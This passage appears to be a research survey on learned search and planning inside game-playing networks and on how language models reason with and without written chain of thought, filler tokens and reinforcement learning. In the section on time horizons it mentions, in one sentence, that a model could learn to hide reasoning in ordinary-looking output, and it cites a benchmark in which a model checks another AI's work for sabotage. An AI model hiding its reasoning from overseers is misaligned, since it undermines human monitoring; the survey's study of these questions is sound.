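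Public data seldom separate the two kinds of pressure. The FrontierMath comparison ran o4-mini at high effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort, so some of the drop in tokens may come from the setting and some from better training. McFadyen and colleagues provide more informative evidence, finding that output tokens fell on four of six tests. Every model had the same very large budget, so tighter spending limits can't explain the drop. Either shorter reasoning learned in training or a larger network that needs fewer written steps could explain it.

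## Search found inside game-playing networks

Giving a network more run-time compute doesn't show whether it uses that compute to search. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations as it runs. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play Sokoban and chess, because a computer can find good moves in these games to compare with what the network computes. Hubinger and colleagues predict that plentiful run-time compute makes learned search more likely, so the amount each network had also matters.

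In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means comparing several whole or partial plans and selecting the best, so a network can have a plan without searching, for example by extending a single route with learned rules.

### Probes and interventions

As a network runs, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from these numbers. In a Sokoban network, a probe might use the activations *g* for one square of the board to predict which way the network will push a box off that square. It has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and it scores each answer *k* with its own list of weights:

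$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With 32 activations per square, it has only 160 weights, so it can do little more than read off what the network has already computed. A large probe might work out the answer from the board by itself. Researchers also train the same probe on the raw board, or on a copy of the network with random weights. If those probes do much worse, the trained network must have computed the information.

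Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For that, researchers need an intervention, which changes the activations and tests whether the behaviour changes to match. The probe's own weights indicate what to change. If *p* is the list of weights for "up", Taufeeque and colleagues change the activations *h* to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

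This is the smallest change that raises the score for "up" to a chosen level α. If the score is 3, α is 10 and the squared length of *p* is 5, the formula adds 1.4 times *p*, which raises the score by 7. If the network uses this part of its state as a plan, it should now push the box up. Other interventions set some activations to zero or replace them with activations from a run on a slightly different input.

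### Sokoban agents with extra time

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. They wrote no search code and gave the networks no separate model for predicting the results of moves.

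The best design, DRC, is a recurrent network that carries a grid-shaped state, matching the board, from one move to the next. A DRC(3,3) network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels. A large non-recurrent network solved 96 percent, and the best network with a structure designed for planning solved 84 percent.

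To test whether DRC networks could use extra time, Guez and colleagues made them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the networks could update only their internal state while the board stayed the same. The networks then solved about 5 percent more levels from a medium-difficulty set. A simpler recurrent network, whose state had no grid layout, gained nothing, so recurrence alone was not enough to benefit from the extra time. Guez and colleagues also compared learned and hand-written search on the hardest levels. A DRC network with nine layers solved 80 percent of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

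Guez and colleagues judged planning only by a network's behaviour, including its ability to use extra time. A network could pass that test by applying more heuristics one after another, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million weights, and examined its internal workings. It solved 76.6 percent of medium levels. Six extra steps raised that by 4.7 percent, but results fell slightly beyond 16 steps, a mild case of the overthinking seen in other looped networks.

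A probe for the direction of future box pushes scored 86.4 on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missed predictions, and it predicted more than 90 percent of pushes 50 steps ahead. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box, the network followed the change 49 percent of the time, but many of the changes would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end. When they tried every other direction and counted a success if any safe one worked, the rate was 82.5 percent. Changing the planned direction of the player worked only 7 percent of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

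During the extra steps, the plan became longer and more accurate. On levels that the network needed extra time to solve, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing pushes that the network can't undo.

The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of some levels, the player walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. The plan improved by 0.96 F1 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 during other steps at the same stage of a level. Making the player stand still for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the player stood still more, but the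 total time it spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant.

In this case, the time penalty didn't train away the extra computation. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and finishing a level earned 10, so a few extra steps were worthwhile if they avoided a fatal push. A much larger penalty might have pushed the network toward precomputed heuristics, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, but these runs didn't test that.

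### Plans that change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tracked plans as they formed in a DRC(3,3) network that solved 97.3 percent of new levels. Their 160-weight probes for box directions in the network's second layer had F1 scores between 91 and 93 for each direction. The same probes trained on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 31 for the fourth.

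When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels, the network drew a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. Standing still for five steps gave the network 15 more runs through its layers, and its plans became steadily more accurate over those runs.

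The probes also helped to rule out the possibility that the network stored a list of its next ten actions. Probes trained to read such a list did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network seems to plan where things will move rather than when it will act.

Bush and colleagues then built 400 test levels, 200 with a short and a long route for the player and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They tried to make the network take the longer route by editing its plan. Editing the player's route worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, while random edits of the same size worked in about 30 percent. Editing a box's route worked in 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random edits. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as extra steps began to help.

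These test levels were simple and derived from only 50 handmade designs. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on much harder standard levels, where the edits had an effect only with the adjustable formula above. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once the editing stopped, which is further evidence that it keeps revising its plan.

Bush and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move, and DRC(1,9), which has one layer and runs it nine times per move. Every network in the table performs a total of nine layer computations per move.

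| Network | Study | New ordinary levels solved | Extra steps | Gain on medium levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | Guez and colleagues | 99% | up to 10 | about 5% |
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 99.3% | 6 | 4.7% |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 94.2% | 5 | 5.3% |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 84.9% | 5 | 0.8% |

Five extra steps added 45 layer runs to each of the last two networks, but the nine-layer network improved far more. DRC(1,9) had only one layer to hold its rules, so it may never have learned a step worth repeating many more times. Run-time compute was a poor substitute for weights here, although these two networks also had less training than the others.

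Networks without a loop can also form plans. Bush and colleagues found that plans in a 24-block network of this kind grew more accurate from layer to layer, at least through the first ten. Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same in a nine-block network, where a probe reading all the layers had an F1 score of 84.5. But this network must rebuild its plan from scratch at every move, so its plans don't improve over time. It solved 59.4 percent of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6 percent with less than half as many weights.

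### Whether the Sokoban networks search

Bush and colleagues compare the DRC network's learned method to a bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. Some groups of activations, called channels, each stand for one direction. A high value in the "right" channel at a square means a box on that square will get pushed right. The weights linking these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they can extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative values at obstacles stop paths from passing through them.

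This procedure uses knowledge of how the game works, but it could find a route without ever comparing two finished routes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes replaced one plan with another. They did not find that it held several plans at once or scored each one in order to choose. They also measured how many extra steps each level needed, and this did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense of the word.

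The two groups agree on most of the evidence but differ over what to call it. Bush and colleagues treat a change of route as a sign that the network has evaluated the old one, and they support this mainly with examples. But a network could also change its route by repairing a single plan whenever part of it hits an obstacle, without scoring alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the network to score its options against an objective it represents internally, and nobody has found such an objective in these networks. The closest thing is a prediction of total reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think the network may compute largely by counting the squares it will step on.

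The network can solve some boards larger than any in training, which suggests that it learned a general procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its fixed-size final layers with probes, and the network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. But in a series of winding corridors, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed at 16 × 16 and beyond, however many extra steps it had. A correct path-extending procedure should only need more steps for a longer corridor, so the network's version must be imperfect.

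### Look-ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela Chess Zero's network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It chooses a move in one pass, without the engine's tree search, so it can't take extra steps. They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, expecting shallow heuristics to fail on them. In each puzzle, the solver has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the solver plays a third move.

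The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for the third move on the square where the piece would land.

1. They made a small change to the position, such as removing one piece, that greatly changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's.
2. They ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
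3. They measured how far the probability of the winning move fell.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take 50 percent down to 37 percent.

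Jenner and colleagues also found a component in layer 12 that passes information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. It does this through one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow the legal moves of particular pieces, such as the knight, and seem to work out what a piece could do after the third move. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

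A network that answers in one pass can therefore look ahead at least a little. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are hard for simple rules, which made this result more likely. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The tests followed only one line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares several.

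Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the same network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from position to position. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which is closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues tested.

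Leela's training may explain why it can look ahead with so little run-time compute. The network learned to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version of itself, so some of its look-ahead may be a compressed form of those searches. Jenner and colleagues raise the possibility that the chess transformer Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates also looks ahead, because it is similar to Leela in design and strength.

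### Heuristics that override look-ahead

Look-ahead found inside a network doesn't necessarily determine the network's moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations after each layer straight to the stage that chooses a move, to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. Playing strength rose to 993 Elo after six layers, then barely changed, reaching 1,082 after eleven. It was 1,670 after fourteen layers and 2,268 for the full network. The early ratings may be too low, because the stage that chooses a move was trained only on the final layer's activations.

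Sometimes a middle layer had the winning move but the full network played a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles among positions they chose much as Jenner and colleagues had, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. Repeating the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles showed the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network had represented the winning line and then rejected it.

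In 87 percent of these puzzles the winning line included a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network preferred a quiet move. Later layers increasingly favoured safe positions over aggressive ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network played the winning move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Preferring safety is sensible in most positions, but here it overrode a better move found by look-ahead.

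In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a search one move deep would have ranked the correct move higher. A little more run-time compute could fix many of these errors without changing the weights.

Looped networks that seemed to have learned a general procedure may also be using heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Knutson and colleagues, who argue that looped networks such as the maze solvers generalise less well than they appear to and fail to learn correct algorithms.

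### The missing comparison

If the selection argument is right, a network trained with more run-time compute will learn more search. None of these studies tests this by varying only the run-time compute budget during training and then inspecting the resulting networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues come close to testing this with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. DRC(1,1) also holds plans and benefits from extra steps, but its plans for moves further ahead are less accurate than DRC(3,3)'s. These results fit the prediction, but DRC(3,3) has more layers and 30 percent more weights, so its better accuracy may come from the extra capacity.

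DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) would make a better pair because they have the same number of weights, as Guez and colleagues note. Researchers have looked inside both, but in separate studies that don't allow a comparison, because Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(1,1) for 2 billion steps, while Bush and colleagues trained DRC(1,9) for 100 million and used different probes and test levels.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) varied the number of planning steps a Sokoban agent takes before each move, and gave the agent a learned model of the game in which to try out moves. The agent had to learn how to use this model, but the design already supplied a way to search. The paper compared agents by how many levels they solved, which doesn't show whether agents with fewer steps relied more on heuristics.

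A direct test would train copies of the same one-layer network, running the layer one, three, nine or 27 times per move, with several random starting points for each setting. Because running the layer more often also uses more training compute, researchers would need to compare the networks both after the same number of games and after the same amount of training compute. They would also need to compare networks that solve equally many levels, since a stronger network will usually have more accurate plans whatever method it uses. If the selection argument is right, networks with more runs should contain longer plans and, more importantly, several competing plans with a value for each. If they contain only a better version of the same single plan, more run-time compute has improved the procedure without turning it into search.

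Evidence of search inside a network might also depend on the game. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on a small version of Pac-Man, their Sokoban probe for the player's route found little. It worked only after they limited it to the next 16 steps, possibly because moving ghosts make longer plans less useful.

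## How language models reason with and without written steps

Sokoban and chess networks plan entirely in their activations, but a language model can also reason in text. Writing out its reasoning lets a model take more sequential steps than the layers of one forward pass allow, and reasoning training rewards models for using text this way. That training might shift some reasoning from the forward pass into text, or it might add written reasoning without changing what the forward pass does.

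### Time horizons without written reasoning

A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure for models that can write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) applied it to models that answer at once. The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and limits on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning first. For one set of command-line tasks, the prompt also banned comments and planning inside the code, because a model can reason there.

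For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the human time *t* for each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models, and the success rate is 50 percent where log *t* = *a*/*b*. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 percent of one-minute questions and 20 percent of 16-minute questions. These rates are equally far from 50 percent on the curve, so the model's horizon, where its success rate is 50 percent, is midway between 1 and 16 minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is four minutes.

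Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 percent interval 167 to 691). With written reasoning, Kwa and colleagues at METR had measured a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. At those rates, the horizon grows about fourfold in two years without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which produced most of the later gains.

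The forward pass kept improving while companies introduced reasoning training. But each new model also differed from the last in size and data, so reasoning training may have slightly weakened the forward pass while larger networks more than made up for the loss. A cleaner test would compare one model's answers before and after reasoning training, with written reasoning blocked both times.

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the team ran small trials for others, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. With measured times only, the horizon doubles every 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days. Doubling every 166 days would be faster than the trend with written reasoning, so although written reasoning probably improves faster, there is still some doubt.

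A second scale measures difficulty without human times. The reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and the question's difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days (341 to 571). This interval is narrower partly because it excludes uncertainty in the token counts.

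Some questions test factual recall, so a model that knows more gets a longer horizon. Human time can also be a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model. Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take people under a minute and on those that take an hour, but badly on five-minute ones. Most of the hour-long questions in the main analysis came from one benchmark, in which a model looks for sabotage in the record of another AI's work. A person probably spends most of that hour reading, which the model does in a single pass. Dropping any one benchmark didn't change the overall trend much.

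Other limitations make the estimate too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they may do it badly for lack of practice, and a model could learn to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking output. If the trend continues, models working without written reasoning will be able to do tasks that take people about seven minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

### Tokens that carry no information

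Researchers can also give a model more room to compute by inserting filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at every filler position, and the pass that produces the answer can draw on the results. But filler, unlike a written step, doesn't feed a result back into the first layer, so it lets the model do more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of them.

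Filler tokens, such as dots, might help a model add two facts. To add the atomic number of iron to the number of US states, a model has to recall 26 and 50 before it can produce 76, and with filler it could look up the two numbers at different positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested open models on such sums. DeepSeek's score rose from 21.1 to 24.1 percent with 50 dots, and Moonshot AI's Kimi rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent with 50 counting tokens. Filler also helped on questions where the model has to identify an unnamed city or chemical element to find a letter position, and on equations that it solves through an intermediate variable. Filler before the question didn't help, as you'd expect if the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

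Neither of those two models was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. However, the paper cites experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Ward and colleagues extended, that found gains from filler in reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On harder tasks, the gains grew smoothly with the amount of filler. These models can therefore still compute between the question and the answer after reasoning training.

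The gains from filler depend heavily on the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights on three synthetic tasks. All types of filler helped the model keep count of variables, but none helped on the arithmetic task, where its accuracy stayed near zero. On four-digit multiplication, which the model got right 90.6 percent of the time without filler, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy almost to zero. Filler never helped as much as ordinary written reasoning.

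Smaller models seem to gain more from filler tokens. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on two multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points, but models with 14 and 32 billion weights gained much less than smaller ones. A large network may already have enough room in a single pass for the calculations these questions need. The tests don't rule out another explanation, that a few extra tokens change how a small model formats its answer.

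Models can also learn to use such tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) credits Goyal and colleagues (2024) with introducing a pause token that gives a model time before it answers. By contrast, the student models that Deng and colleagues trained to multiply used no intermediate tokens.

### Backtracking and checking in the text

Written reasoning helps more than filler, so its content must matter. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied which content matters using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

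Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted four behaviours in the written answers: backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), verification (checking a result against what the problem asks for), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into smaller parts) and backward chaining (working from the target toward the starting numbers).

Two models with 3 billion weights each went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it checked its work and backtracked more. Llama rarely did either at any stage. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and even more often than a Llama model with over 20 times as many weights.

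That comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama on example solutions to Countdown puzzles before reinforcement learning began, and varied what the examples contained.

| Examples Llama saw first | Result after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 30% |
| Empty reasoning | 30–35% |
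| Placeholder text as long as real reasoning | 30–35% |
| Reasoning with backtracking | similar to Qwen or better |
| Reasoning with all four behaviours but only wrong answers | the same as with correct answers |

Placeholder text as long as real reasoning didn't help Llama. Wrong answers in the examples did no harm, presumably because Llama lacked the habit of trying something and rejecting it, and reinforcement learning corrected the answers later. After Llama had trained on examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Countdown has few enough combinations that trying one after another works well. Subgoals might help more with a proof or a large program.

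Models can also learn these behaviours from ordinary text. Researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, which they had selected for the behaviours and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Training on the same amount of text without the behaviours made little difference.

At first, Qwen wrote out its checks, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later in training, it listed one attempt after another and stopped at the right one, without commenting on the failures. The comparison with the target must have moved from the text into the forward pass. Reasoning training can therefore move work out of the text as well as into it, and counting written checks can miss some of the search.

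Counting could also overstate how much a model searches, since a model may write "let me check" without checking anything and then repeat its earlier conclusion. The experiments on Llama rule this out for Countdown, where backtracking clearly improved results, but they used small models and a puzzle that is hard to solve without trying combinations. Like the logic puzzles of Hu and colleagues, they don't show how much a model searches on an ordinary question.

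### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if some of the model's successful attempts already contain it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same limit applies to reasoning in general. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve in any number of attempts. The table shows the result for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics.

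| Steps of reinforcement learning | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than doubled the model's score with one attempt but slightly lowered its score with 256 attempts. After step 150, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Much of what the model learned after that step therefore applied only to the training problems.

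The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics with images. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had also solved 19 of those. But a model of the same size that learned from R1's traces solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts.

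Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's answers, using perplexity, which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less expected. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, like those the original tends to write itself. This is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems because it covers only two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the perplexity by only 1.4 percent.

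Extra attempts can also produce right answers from wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if another language model also judged its reasoning sound. By that standard, a model with 32 billion weights did better after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

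They also give a reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In DeepSeek's GRPO method, the average training signals are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

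With *p* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average signal is about +1.0 for sound reasoning and −0.4 for flawed reasoning, so training tends to favour sound reasoning. But a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer still gets a signal of +1.2, so the argument depends on flawed attempts rarely reaching the right answer.

Guessing explains only part of what Yue's group found. They read the successful attempts at the hardest AIME problems, and the original model's reasoning was sound on five of the six problems they could judge. The original models also caught up on code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

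Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the falling totals hide real gains. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Overtraining here means continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. In a typical run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and the model would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

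Researchers tracked the problems that their 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made some of these solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on hard tests rose above the original model's. On such problems, training can only push the model away from what it has just tried. Their final method, which concentrates on these problems, raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 16 to 19 of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 14.

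A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256, so training may have made rare solutions more common instead of creating new ones. Chen and colleagues also used only one training set and one size of model.

The scores allow a rough comparison between this kind of training and extra attempts at run time. On MATH-500, the original model solved 64.5 percent of problems with one attempt and 76.2 percent with two. After 20 passes of GRPO through the training problems, it solved 77.5 percent with one. On a harder set of olympiad problems, the original model solved 28.5 percent with one attempt and 38.5 percent with two, while the trained model solved 39.6 percent with one. For a user who can recognise a correct answer, the training helped slightly more than a second attempt. A user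 who can't check answers gains more from the training, because it improves the first attempt.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that training can produce new abilities. Its authors turned Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building robot-sorting factories, into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000, so replacing training with more samples from the original model would have taken a great deal of compute.

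Ordinary GRPO also failed, because it learns from differences between attempts and every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning first narrows what a model can solve, then widens it if training goes on long enough. The Manufactoria run fits that account, but after 450 steps the Qwen model in the table was still getting worse at 256 attempts. Longer training alone was not enough there, so the partial credit probably mattered more. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a middle position, in which reinforcement learning mostly improves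 selection where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability.

### Combining known steps

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes all ten in about one attempt in 1,000. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model succeeds in 35 percent of attempts, although it has learned no new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small tasks it can already solve, and so builds long solutions that the original model lacked.

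Models' ability to combine skills depends on what they have practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five subproblems if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, although it could solve each subproblem on its own. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills, but these often didn't carry over to problems combining them, and there was almost no success on problems that required a new strategy. Sun's models also handled combinations of practised skills but mostly failed when a problem required an unfamiliar approach. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for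 the combined tasks.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree of operations and tracks which tree shapes a model can produce. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used tree shapes it hadn't seen. It learned shallow, balanced shapes such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deep ones. It continued to fail more often on shapes with most of the operations on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), perhaps because it has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

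Written reasoning is partly recall and partly search. The weights supply sums, familiar methods and a first combination to try, and writing lets the model reject one combination and try the next. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made useful parts of the reasoning more reliable. It lengthened the search when the model already sometimes backtracked or had some practice at combining steps. In Manufactoria, the model found a working solution only after training rewarded partial ones.
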